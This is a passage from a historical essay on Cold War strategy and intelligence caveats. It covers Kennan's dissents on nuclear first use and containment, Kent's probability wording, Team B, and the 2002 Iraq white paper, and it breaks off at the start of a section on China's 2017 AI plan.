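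Because Eisenhower had a budget ceiling in mind, his advisers had to rank threats and weapons against each other early on, and the Gaither panel made this easier by ranking its own proposals. Officials could then accept much of the first $19 billion and leave most of the rest. NSC-68 had given them no such cutoff. The council's minutes suggest, however, that a ceiling is more useful for trimming a programme than for judging one. Senior officials rejected shelters mainly because they thought shelters would frighten allies and save too little.

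This would have gone less smoothly under a president whom generals could intimidate. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, and he questioned the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on how many minutes fifteen bombers needed to leave a runway. When the Air Force told senators that he was endangering the country, a large part of the answer was his own reputation, which no procedure can give his successors.

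Eisenhower's restraint also had dangers. NSC 162/2 allowed him to spend less on armies because it promised to use nuclear weapons, and he told the Gaither group that "maximum massive retaliation" remained the crux of American defence. The panel had asked for more forces to fight small wars and for a study of when, if ever, to use nuclear weapons in them. In January 1958 the Defense Department agreed in principle that the forces should grow, but it wanted to postpone the decision until a national study was complete, and the plan for that study was still about two months away. NSC-68 had warned against relying on atomic bombs with few troops ready to fight. Eisenhower understood that argument and accepted the risk, partly because he doubted that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union could stay small.

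## Kennan's dissent and the dispute over whether he was misread

Kennan tried to persuade the State Department not to depend on nuclear weapons almost four years before Eisenhower adopted a strategy of nuclear retaliation. He failed, and left Washington within the year. For most of the next five decades, he argued against policies that others regarded as applications of his ideas.

### The memorandum of January 1950

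In October 1949, after the Soviet atomic test, the Policy Planning Staff began to review the American position on international control of atomic energy. The United States officially supported a United Nations plan under which an international authority would own and run every dangerous atomic facility. The Soviet Union had rejected it. Meanwhile, several physicists and politicians were pressing for a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

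Kennan got little encouragement from the experts he consulted. The State Department's *Minutes of the Fifth Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949) record that Karl Compton, who ran the Pentagon's research board, said he would not support giving up atomic energy for both war and peace, because the Russians were much stronger in conventional weapons.

Acheson was still undecided. On 3 November Kennan told him that the government was in danger of "finding our whole policy tied to the atom bomb". He asked whether building the hydrogen bomb without offering Moscow any way out wouldn't be "pushing the Russians against a closed door". Kennan thought they would not leave eastern Europe while its countries had nowhere to go except the American camp. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff, Department of State* (1949) show that Nitze wanted to put the burden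 of proof on anyone who claimed the weapon would bring no advantage. Acheson suggested an 18-to-24-month suspension of work on it, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary", during which the country would seek an agreement. If none was in sight by then, the country would go ahead.

Kennan finished his memorandum of more than seventy pages on 20 January 1950. By then he had handed the planning staff to Nitze and had only the title of counselor. He wanted the government to decide whether it would use atomic weapons from the start of a major war, as an ordinary part of its forces, or keep them only to deter an enemy from using them and to retaliate if it did. Military planners assumed the first policy, while American diplomats at the United Nations were calling for abolition. Kennan argued that if the weapons were only for deterrence, the country would need a fairly small number, and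 a hydrogen bomb would add little.

Kennan favoured keeping nuclear weapons only for deterrence, and wanted the United States to work towards giving up first use, meaning their use against an enemy who had not used them. Washington had never promised to use them first, but it had, in his words in *The Illusion of Nuclear Security* (1981), "reserved to ourselves" the right to do so whenever it suited American purposes. His objection was partly moral and partly about the purpose of war. He thought a government could not change an adversary's behaviour by destroying his cities, and he doubted that a country which planned to destroy them could keep its aims limited.

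Kennan also thought an imperfect agreement on atomic energy might be safer than an unlimited arms race. The draft included a temporary scheme, published by two scientists in 1947, for doing without the large reactors that produced bomb material.

John Hickerson, the assistant secretary responsible for United Nations affairs, disliked almost all of the draft. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, objected that it treated the atomic bomb as ethically different from other weapons and relied too much on Soviet good faith. Forty-nine countries had voted in November to reaffirm the principles of the existing plan, and the Soviet government had known about it for more than two years without responding, so he thought the next move was Moscow's. Above all, he thought it made "absolutely no sense" to give up the country's main offensive weapon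 unless the Soviet army shrank too. The state of the atomic talks did not help Kennan either. Russell (1950), in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded that shortly before Kennan finished, allied diplomats were preparing for a possible Soviet walkout from the next session, due on 19 January.

Nitze's position was closer to Kennan's than their reputations suggest. On 17 January he advised Acheson to begin a review of strategy with a presumption in favour of using atomic weapons only in retaliation, according to the *NSC-68* chapter of his biography. Three months later *NSC-68*, which his group drafted, rejected a public promise to do so. It accepted that the United States would be better off in the long run if nobody had atomic weapons in peacetime. But it argued that, with so few troops ready to fight, Moscow would take a promise as an admission of weakness and allies would conclude that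 the Americans meant to abandon them. It also doubted that the Kremlin would pay much attention to a declaration, and saw no hope of negotiating international control of atomic weapons until there had been a "genuine and drastic change" in Soviet policy.

Both men wanted the United States to depend less on the bomb. Nitze thought it needed much larger conventional forces before it could promise not to use the bomb. Kennan thought two or three Marine divisions would be enough, because he did not expect the Soviet Union to invade western Europe. If an invasion was a serious possibility, Nitze had the better argument, since such a promise would have left the Soviet army's advantage intact. But Kennan was right that it would be hard to give up a strategy once the armed services had planned around it.

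Kennan's memorandum came too late to affect the decision on the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, reconstructed that decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. By 19 January 1950 the Joint Chiefs had persuaded Truman that the United States could not let the Soviet Union be the only country with the weapon. When Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission brought him their recommendation on 31 January, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and everyone nodded.

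Bundy noticed that Kennan never asked how many atomic bombs the United States had. This was strange for someone who thought the country relied on them too heavily, even if his argument didn't depend on the number in principle. Bundy also thought the government had missed a more modest proposal. Two physicists on the commission's advisory committee, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had suggested a mutual pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and pointed out that other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. This would have partly answered Truman's question without inspectors in Russia. Kennan's paper covered all of atomic policy, which gave its critics much to object to. J. Robert Oppenheimer had warned him that any plan looser than the official one would start an argument too long for the plan to influence the decision.

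Acheson rejected the proposals. He later claimed to have told Kennan to resign and "preach his Quaker gospel" outside the department, but The Foreign Service Journal finds no evidence that he said it. He had persuaded Kennan to take a leave of absence instead of resigning. According to the National Archives' *George Kennan Says Farewell to the Policy Planning Staff, 1950* (2019), Kennan had come to see that he was out of step with Acheson and other senior officials. When he sent Acheson some thoughts on the Far East in August 1950, he expected them to be "too remote from general thinking in the Government" to be of much use.

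### Arguing from outside

Kennan spent the rest of his life as a historian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, apart from short terms as ambassador to Moscow and later to Yugoslavia, and a summer leading a team in Eisenhower's Solarium exercise. His next major dissent came in November and December 1957, when he gave the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC radio series, to a much larger audience than the memorandum had reached. He proposed that American, British and Soviet troops withdraw from the centre of Europe and that Germany reunite outside both alliances. He also advised against placing nuclear weapons on the continent. He had used the same reasoning in a meeting with Acheson in November 1949, when he argued that the Russians could not leave eastern Europe if doing so meant handing it to the other side.

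The lectures caused an uproar, particularly in West Germany, whose government had staked its future on NATO. In January 1958 Acheson said in a statement that Kennan had never understood the realities of power and took "a rather mystical attitude" towards them. His article "The Illusion of Disengagement", published in *Foreign Affairs* that spring, argued that a withdrawal would expose western Europe to Soviet pressure. Lippmann, who had proposed much the same withdrawal in 1947, defended Kennan. Kennan had predicted in a letter that November that his path and Lippmann's would eventually meet, and Wright remarks that Kennan's was the more tortuous.

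Policy moved the other way when NATO leaders, meeting in Paris as the series ended in mid-December, agreed to stock nuclear warheads in Europe. Soviet forces had crushed an uprising in Hungary a year earlier, which made it harder to believe that Moscow would leave voluntarily. Acheson's worry about what would happen after an American withdrawal was also reasonable. Nobody tested Kennan's proposal in negotiation, so we cannot know whether the Soviet Union would have accepted it.

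On 10 February 1966 Kennan testified on Vietnam before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, at televised hearings chaired by J. William Fulbright. He said that if the United States were not already fighting there, he would know of no reason to start. He didn't recommend leaving at once. He wanted to limit the fighting to what was needed to hold defensible areas, and to end American involvement as soon as the country could do so without great damage to its prestige. He thought the world would have more respect for "a resolute and courageous liquidation of unsound positions" than for the stubborn pursuit of unpromising aims. He also made a belated correction to the X Article, conceding that he should have written that some areas of the world were more important than others.

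President Johnson had already flown to Honolulu that week to meet South Vietnam's leaders, which drew some attention away from the hearings. CBS showed comedy reruns instead of Kennan's testimony, and the president of its news division resigned in protest. Within about a month, public approval of Johnson's handling of the war fell from 63 percent to 49 percent. Kennan was only one of several witnesses, and the news from the war was bad, so it is impossible to know how much he contributed to that fall. The hearings made opposition more respectable by showing viewers that a founder of Cold War policy opposed the war. But the number of American troops in Vietnam roughly doubled during 1966 and passed half a million in 1968.

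Kennan returned to first use in 1982, in a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Bundy, the former defense secretary Robert McNamara and the arms negotiator Gerard Smith. The four asked NATO to consider a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They argued that nobody had given a persuasive reason to think even a small nuclear exchange would stay small. They accepted that the alliance would need to be confident in its conventional defences, a condition close to the one Nitze had set in 1950, and thought it could afford them.

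Secretary of State Alexander Haig rejected no first use in a speech as the article appeared, saying that its advocates seldom also proposed restoring the draft, tripling the armed forces and putting the economy on a wartime footing. Four West Germans, including a former defence minister, replied in the next issue that the threat of nuclear use prevented conventional as well as nuclear war, and that Germans would be the first to suffer if deterrence failed. The American Catholic bishops, however, endorsed a move towards no first use in 1983. The United States kept the option of first use, and the Biden administration again declined to make a no-first-use pledge in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy.

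In June 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Kennan had cited its repeated offers as a reason for Washington to respond, but Warsaw Pact papers that came to light after 1989 showed exercises in which its forces used nuclear weapons early. Nitze's group had been right to be wary of declarations. In 1999, however, Nitze wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw no compelling reason for the United States not to get rid of its nuclear weapons unilaterally. His view that conventional strength had to come first had hardly changed, but by then he thought American conventional weapons were accurate enough to replace nuclear ones.

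In February 1997 Kennan wrote in the same newspaper that expanding NATO towards Russia's borders would be the "most fateful error" of American policy since the Cold War. He expected it to strengthen nationalist and militarist opinion in Russia and to damage Russian democracy. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs that President Clinton asked him why Kennan wasn't right. Talbott reminded him that Kennan had opposed the creation of NATO, and Clinton seemed satisfied. In July the alliance invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to join. The Senate approved their admission by 80 votes to 19 the following April.

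Russian politics did turn in the direction Kennan feared, and many people have quoted him since Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. But this doesn't establish his claim that NATO enlargement would cause the turn. Supporters of enlargement point out that Russia has invaded only countries outside the alliance, while critics answer that the prospect of further enlargement provoked the invasions.

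### What Kennan had meant by containment

In his 1967 memoirs, Kennan said that he had meant "the political containment of a political threat" and that readers had misunderstood him for twenty years. American Foreign Relations reports that some scholars considered this disingenuous. Kennan reprinted the X Article in a 1951 book without correcting it and offered no public clarification until 1955.

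In his 1976 article in *Slavic Review*, Wright tested the claim against Kennan's papers from 1944 to 1947. In a September 1946 lecture, Kennan had said that American superiority should allow the country to contain the Russians "both militarily and politically". In January 1947 he told a business group that the United States needed an atomic monopoly, superiority in the air and a mobile task force to deal with "unruly people elsewhere". In February he suggested that fear of the atomic bomb might push Moscow into accepting the American plan to control atomic energy. In April he told an audience at the Air War College that about ten well-aimed atomic bombs could practically cripple Russia's capacity to make war.

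Wright also found evidence that supports Kennan. In May 1947, two months before the X Article appeared, Kennan told military audiences that the "big stick" was only part of the formula and that the contest was mainly a political war. That August he told two senior officials that the country should try to forget Truman's promise to help free peoples everywhere. These remarks matter because Kennan made them before Lippmann published his criticism, when he had no need to defend himself.

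In April 1948 Kennan drafted a letter to Lippmann that he never sent. He wrote that the Russians did not want to invade anyone but preferred to work through local communists, and that containment meant encouraging other countries to resist them. He called it an "absurdity" to suppose that the United States would have to defend militarily every country it supported. He also wrote that containment had "worked better than I would have dared to hope". At that point he disagreed with Lippmann's reading of the policy, and his serious disagreement with the policy itself came later.

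Kennan replied to Wright in the same issue and accused him of writing polemic. He doubted that he had ever spoken of "preventive war" and insisted that he had vehemently opposed sending American troops to Greece. Wright answered with longer extracts in *A Reply to George F. Kennan*. Kennan had used the phrase at the Air War College, when someone asked him about war with Russia. He said that if Soviet war-making potential grew considerably faster than America's, "we would be justified in considering a preventive war", but added that there was a good chance of a peaceful solution.

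The Greek evidence is less clear. In December 1947 an official recorded Kennan as suggesting "very careful consideration" of sending combat troops, who might be hard to withdraw. That sounds more like a warning than a proposal. But he went on to say that southern Greece might be a better place for them, an odd remark from a vehement opponent of sending troops. Wright admitted one careless error, presenting the official's paraphrase as Kennan's own words. In letters to *Slavic Review*, one reader complained of Kennan's "petulant dismissal" of Wright, while another wrote that Wright was not quite fair to Kennan.

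Wright concluded that Kennan had not fully seen where his own ideas led, and that their ambiguity "invited the kinds of interpretations he would later deplore". He also thought American policy would have followed the same course without Kennan.

Kennan's support for covert operations makes the word "political" harder to take at face value. In May 1948 his staff proposed what they called organised political warfare, and in June the National Security Council approved it in NSC 10/2. The approved methods included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for underground resistance groups, all arranged so that the government could plausibly deny responsibility. Kennan represented the State Department in guiding the new office that ran them. In March, three weeks before he drafted the letter to Lippmann, he had worried that communists would win the Italian election and cabled that it might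 be better for Italy to ban the Communist Party beforehand. He expected the communists to respond with civil war, which would give the United States grounds to reoccupy air bases there.

Kennan told a Senate committee in 1975 that the covert office had not worked out at all as he had conceived it. He had pictured a small facility that might go unused for years. Between 1949 and 1952 the office's staff grew from 302 to 2,812, not counting more than 3,000 contract workers abroad, and its budget grew from about $5 million to $82 million. This probably counts as partial capture. Kennan had not foreseen the scale, but he had recommended the methods and set no limit on the office's size.

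Kennan had also expressed some of the alarm found in NSC-68. According to *Cold Warrior*, another chapter of the Nitze biography from Cornell University Press, he drafted NSC 20/4 of 1948, which described the Soviet leaders' ultimate objective as "the domination of the world".

Later historians have mostly accepted that Kennan's containment was narrower than the policy that followed, but they disagree about how far he was responsible for the difference. John Lewis Gaddis, in *Strategies of Containment* (1982), treats the X Article as a poor guide to Kennan's strategy. Drawing on Kennan's planning papers and lectures, Gaddis concludes that Kennan wanted to keep a few centres of industrial power out of Soviet hands, mainly by economic and political means, and that NSC-68 replaced this with a defence of the whole perimeter. Much of the evidence for Kennan's strategy dates from after he took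 over the planning staff in 1947, and Wright found nothing to show that he was already thinking of those industrial centres when he wrote the article. A report from USIP, a research institute that Congress founded, similarly describes how quickly Kennan's thinking changed once he had to recommend policy as well as assess the threat.

Frank Costigliola puts more weight on the language. In a 1997 article he argued that Kennan's emotional descriptions made the Soviet leaders seem pathological and negotiation with them pointless. His biography *Kennan: A Life between Worlds* (2023) describes a man whose idea helped start the Cold War and who spent half a century trying to end it. Fredrik Logevall and Campbell Craig argue in *America's Cold War* (2009) that the United States dealt effectively with the Soviet threat to Europe early on, but that by then the effort had created politicians and institutions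 with an interest in continuing the struggle. If they are right, Kennan's wording mattered less than he or Wright supposed.

The historian Anders Stephanson wrote a highly critical study of Kennan in 1989. Their letters in *Correspondence, 1981–97* (Stephanson and Kennan, 2025) show that Kennan received the study with respect and recognised himself in it.

The documents support Kennan's claim that in 1947 he saw the threat as mainly political and did not want to station troops around the Soviet border, but not the stronger impression he gave in 1967 that military power had little to do with containment. He had relied on American military superiority all along and had considered using force in particular places.

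### Why the corrections had less effect

Kennan's early corrections barely circulated. *Life* and *Reader's Digest* reprinted parts of the X Article in 1947, while his letter to Lippmann stayed in his files until he published parts of it twenty years later. The State Department did not publish the January 1950 memorandum until 1977. Kennan, as a serving official, also thought it improper to argue in public. But lack of an audience can't explain what happened afterwards, because far more people probably heard the Reith Lectures or saw the Vietnam hearings than had ever read *Foreign Affairs*.

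Kennan's loss of office only partly explains why his corrections failed, because his influence declined before he lost his job. He was still running the planning staff when he lost the argument over the division of Germany in 1949, and still in the department when Acheson rejected his atomic proposals. The Foreign Service Journal attributes these defeats more simply to his colleagues' unwillingness, after the Soviet atomic test, to risk his being wrong. In the Long Telegram, Kennan had asked officials to be more careful, whereas in many of his corrections he asked them to give up a protection they already had. This probably made the corrections harder to accept, whoever offered them.

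By the 1950s, Kennan also no longer controlled what "containment" meant. Several former colleagues told Wright that they had always assumed it included a military side, and Kennan had not corrected them. At a State Department anniversary in 1987, he remarked that people still often asked him where containment stood (Ahlberg 2024). His fame as its author helped him get a hearing in 1966, but it is less certain that it won him agreement. Anyone who had used the word for twenty years could reply, correctly on some points, that he had changed his mind.

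The budget argument is the hardest to prove. Military spending almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1953, and the covert office grew even faster. The people who depended on this money presumably resisted a return to smaller budgets, but their interests can't account for all the opposition Kennan met. The West Germans who answered him in 1982 feared a war on their own territory, and Talbott dismissed his view in 1997 because of a position he had taken almost fifty years earlier.

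## What happens to caveats when intelligence estimates are published

The limits Kennan put on his warning disappeared as readers described his telegram to one another, and nobody recorded at what point they were lost. Caveats are easier to trace in intelligence estimates because the draft, the classified final text and the public version sometimes all survive. A National Intelligence Estimate is the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question such as whether one country will attack another.

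Writers hedge for different reasons. They may doubt the facts, as the invented hydrologist did when she wrote that the buyers might be speculators. They may limit the remedy, as Kennan did in Part 5 of the Long Telegram when he wrote that no general war was necessary. Or they may state a condition that would reverse their advice, such as "sign the treaty unless the neighbour has already closed the dams". Intelligence analysts normally leave policy to others, so their estimates contain many doubts about facts, some conditions and almost no limits on a remedy.

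### The odds behind a "serious possibility"

In March 1951 the agencies considered whether the Soviet Union's satellites would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Moscow three years earlier. They could not tell what the Kremlin would decide, but concluded from military and propaganda preparations that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". An apparent earlier draft in the CIA's files has "a real possibility" instead. The adjective seems to have been chosen with care, but neither version includes odds.

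Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff came to him a few days after the estimate appeared and asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent doesn't name the chairman, but Nitze held the job at the time. Kent answered that he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

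Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest spread between them, even though the board had spent days agreeing on the sentence. A follow-up estimate repeated the phrase word for word.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that matched words to numbers. They began with eleven phrases but cut the list to five after deciding that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions.

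| Wording | Chance that the event happens |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93 percent, give or take 6 |
| Probable | 75 percent, give or take 12 |
| Chances about even | 50 percent, give or take 10 |
| Probably not | 30 percent, give or take 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7 percent, give or take 5 |

On Kent's chart, the board members' private odds of an attack on Yugoslavia ranged from "probably not" to "probable". Kent wanted to keep "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban adjectives in front of it.

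Some colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss an exact meaning however carefully an analyst expressed it. Kent admitted that this was true and deplored it. He also found a problem with his own scheme, because an analyst following it would describe a 30 percent chance of something grave as "improbable", and the reader would probably relax too much.

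The agencies did not adopt the chart in Kent's time. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, counted probability words in the main judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that analysts used "will" far more than any other, more than 700 times. In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence issued a standard that matches approved phrases to percentage ranges, much as Kent had proposed.

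### Experiments on words and numbers

Kent's survey of a few colleagues was informal, but later experiments support it. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, describes one in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Researchers gave 23 NATO officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, a set of sentences that differed only in the probability phrase, and asked them what percentage each sentence conveyed. The officers largely agreed about "better than even" and disagreed widely about most of the rest.

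Larger experiments have used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, which defines "very likely", for example, as a probability above 90 percent. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues tested a little over 200 people on sentences from the reports, and in 2014 they extended the work to 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the probabilities to be closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. In the 2009 experiment, their interpretations also varied with their opinions about climate change. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought readers closer to the intended meaning, whatever their opinions.

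These experiments measured only understanding, but *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, came closer to testing restraint. National security professionals considered decisions in which the same uncertainty was expressed in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to approve risky actions and more interested in gathering information. This is the best evidence that the form of a hedge can affect what officials do, although the decisions were hypothetical and nobody was pressing participants for a particular answer. When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating.

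Vague wording can reduce alarm as well as increase it. In 1951 it led the Policy Planning Staff to worry less than Kent did. The danger is that readers have to guess the odds themselves, and they are likely to choose odds that suit what they already believe.

### Team B and Soviet aims, 1976

According to Kent, when analysts declined to give an estimate, officials would say it was a pity to have to ask others who knew much less. In 1976 some of the CIA's critics sought estimates elsewhere.

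Critics of the estimates had a reasonable complaint. In 1964 the agencies had estimated that the Soviet Union would have between 400 and 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders would be satisfied with enough missiles to deter an attack. In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that included the physicist Edward Teller, asked President Ford for a competing analysis. Henry Kissinger told Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could be better. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the analysis. When an aide asked permission to send out the ground rules, Bush wrote "let her fly!!" on the note, according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the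 Experiment in Competitive Analysis*.

Two of the three outside teams studied technical questions and worked fairly well with the CIA's analysts. The third, on Soviet objectives, is the one people remember as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and members of the advisory board helped choose the participants. At the team's first meeting (CIA, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives*, 1976), Pipes hoped to recruit Nitze. Nitze joined the team's advisory panel, as did Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official.

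The team's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were known for taking a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether a good case could be made for that view. They concluded that the CIA's analysts had relied too heavily on satellite pictures and intercepted signals, and had filled the gaps by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The team judged that "all the evidence points to an undeviating Soviet commitment" to world hegemony, and that Soviet leaders seemed to have decided they could fight and win a nuclear war. It thought the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. NSC-68 had earlier placed the period of danger in 1954, and the Gaither panel had placed it in 1959.

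The introduction to Team B's report concedes that twelve weeks were clearly too few, that the report "suffers from flaws" and that the members had not tried to weigh Soviet forces against American ones. The six-page summary that follows repeats none of these caveats, and nearly all its judgements are firm. The team was also impatient with other people's doubts. The agencies had written in 1975 that the growth of Soviet forces raised "the elusive question" of whether Moscow wanted superiority. Team B welcomed this as an overdue admission that did not go far enough. Senator Malcolm Wallop later complained that officials wrote "carefully hedged analyses" so that they could claim to have been right whatever happened. Readers like him took a caveat as a sign that the analyst was avoiding the question, so adding more caveats would hardly have helped.

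Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers in December 1976. In January, according to The Harvard Crimson, Pipes told a reporter that the Soviet Union made its pursuit of "global hegemony" clear. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) found the press accounts garbled and one-sided, and could not discover who had leaked the material. It judged that the choice of members had decided the outcome in advance. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that critics are supposed to differ from the people they criticise, and that a similar exercise in 1962 would have recruited sceptics of the missile gap. That is a fair defence of a critique, but a weaker defence of using the result as a second opinion, because nobody appointed a team to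 argue that the agencies were exaggerating the threat. Eisenhower's Solarium exercise had at least set up teams with competing answers.

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, compared Team B's report with later evidence in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Team B had predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, and there were 235. It overrated the accuracy of two large Soviet missiles and expected a mobile missile defence that never appeared. It found no evidence of a new Soviet method of finding submarines, and treated that absence as ominous. It also said the civilian economy did nothing to restrain the Soviet military build-up, although Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of military spending. Garthoff concluded that virtually all Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had worked on earlier estimates himself, but the bomber figures don't depend on his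 judgment.

On Soviet aims the record is more mixed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, published a Pentagon contractor's study based on interviews with Soviet officers and weapons designers. The interviewees recalled that Moscow had sought superiority, particularly in land-based missiles, partly because it feared an American first strike. But a Soviet defence ministry study in 1968 had found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and they said that no one in the leadership believed it would survive one. Team B was therefore probably right that parity would not satisfy the Soviet Union, but wrong in its much more frightening claim that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war.

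Garthoff thinks the Team B exercise had little direct effect on the estimates, beyond making some CIA judgements more equivocal and encouraging military intelligence officers who already agreed with it. By 1980 the CIA's text again described rough parity. The political effect seems to have been larger. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy". Pipes, in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, connected it with the Reagan administration's readiness to talk about prevailing in a nuclear war. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted extracts from Team B's report as a guide to mistakes that American analysts still make.

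### The Iraq estimate and the white paper, 2002

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on war with Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate of Iraq's banned weapons. The agencies finished it in a few weeks, though estimates often take months. On 4 October the CIA released an unclassified version, known as the white paper. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) calls the white paper the only comprehensive assessment the public received before the war.

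Work on the white paper began well before anyone asked for the estimate. The National Security Council requested the paper in May, and Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* includes a draft from July. In October officials merged the paper with declassified parts of the new estimate. The public could not compare the two texts until July 2003, four months after the invasion, when the CIA released the estimate's main findings.

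The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) devotes a chapter to the differences between the classified estimate and the published version. The Los Angeles Times article *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* printed several of them side by side.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
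| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
| Drones for biological attack | Air Force intelligence disagrees | No mention of the disagreement |
| Biological weapons | Iraq could deliver them by bombs, missiles, sprayers or agents | Adds "potentially against the U.S. homeland" |

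The Air Force had more expertise on drones than any other service, so its dissent deserved extra weight. The white paper did mention a dispute over whether Iraq wanted some aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but it attributed the doubts only to "some" specialists. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts.

Officials told the committee that they had removed phrases such as "we judge" for stylistic reasons, because the white paper was to represent the whole government and "we" no longer fitted. This is believable for a single phrase. However, Kent had wanted readers to take "we judge" to mean about three chances in four, and by that standard the edit presented a probability as a fact. Style also cannot explain the words about the US homeland. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and the official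 who supervised the estimate told the committee that they did not know who had inserted them.

Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's vice chairman, observed that the changes all "broke" towards greater danger. He was nearly right, though in one sentence the editors deleted "we assess" but added "probably" before the list of chemical agents. If they had cut words only to save space or improve the prose, there would have been more exceptions.

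Kennan and the Gaither committee had little control over what readers did with the Long Telegram and the Gaither report. In this case, the agencies removed their own caveats, and the white paper carried the seal of the Director of Central Intelligence. Political leaders then went further. On 7 October President Bush warned that the final proof of Iraq's weapons could come as a "mushroom cloud". *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, published by Wyden's office, contrasts this with the white paper, in which the agencies wrote that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it.

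The missing caveats did not necessarily cause the war. The administration was seeking public support before the estimate existed, and members of Congress could read the classified text, though by most accounts few did. Including the caveats would not have corrected the analysis either. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports the committee's finding that the main judgements in the classified version either overstated the intelligence or had no support in it, and that the document did not adequately explain its uncertainty. Iraq had no chemical stockpile, so the hedged figure of "probably at least 100 metric tons" was also wrong, and a hedge like that can make a bad estimate look more careful than it is.

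### The condition that came out in time

Analysts sometimes attach conditions when they cannot give odds. Kent described writing that something would probably continue "only if" several conditions held, and hoping that the reader would keep them in mind. When officials demanded tables on how a foreign country might use nuclear material it did not yet have, his office printed a warning in red across each table in case somebody separated the tables from the text.

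The classified Iraq estimate said that Iraq would probably attempt secret attacks on the United States if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge. An invasion might therefore provoke the kind of attack it was meant to prevent. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) lists this passage among those missing from the white paper, along with the analysts' low confidence about whether a desperate Saddam Hussein would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda.

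This condition did reach the public before the vote. Senator Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, pressed the CIA to declassify it. In a letter dated 7 October, the agency wrote that Iraq seemed for the time being to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but would probably be less restrained if it thought an American attack was inevitable. Newspapers reported the letter, and Tenet said it was consistent with the president's position. Within days, both houses of Congress authorised the use of force by large majorities.

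Supporters of the war could accept the condition and still reject its implication, because they thought an Iraq with more weapons would be more dangerous later. The letter also came three days after the white paper, by which time most members had probably made up their minds. This is only one case, and the experiments on probability words asked people how likely something was. Researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether officials remember the circumstances in which a recommendation no longer applies.

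## AI warnings and the race with China, 2017 to 2024

### China's plan and its American readers

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the national cabinet, released a plan for developing AI up to 2030. In DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, bring "some technologies and applications" to a world-leading level by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council admitted that China lacked high-end chips, major original theoretical results and enough top researchers. It also wanted AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way.

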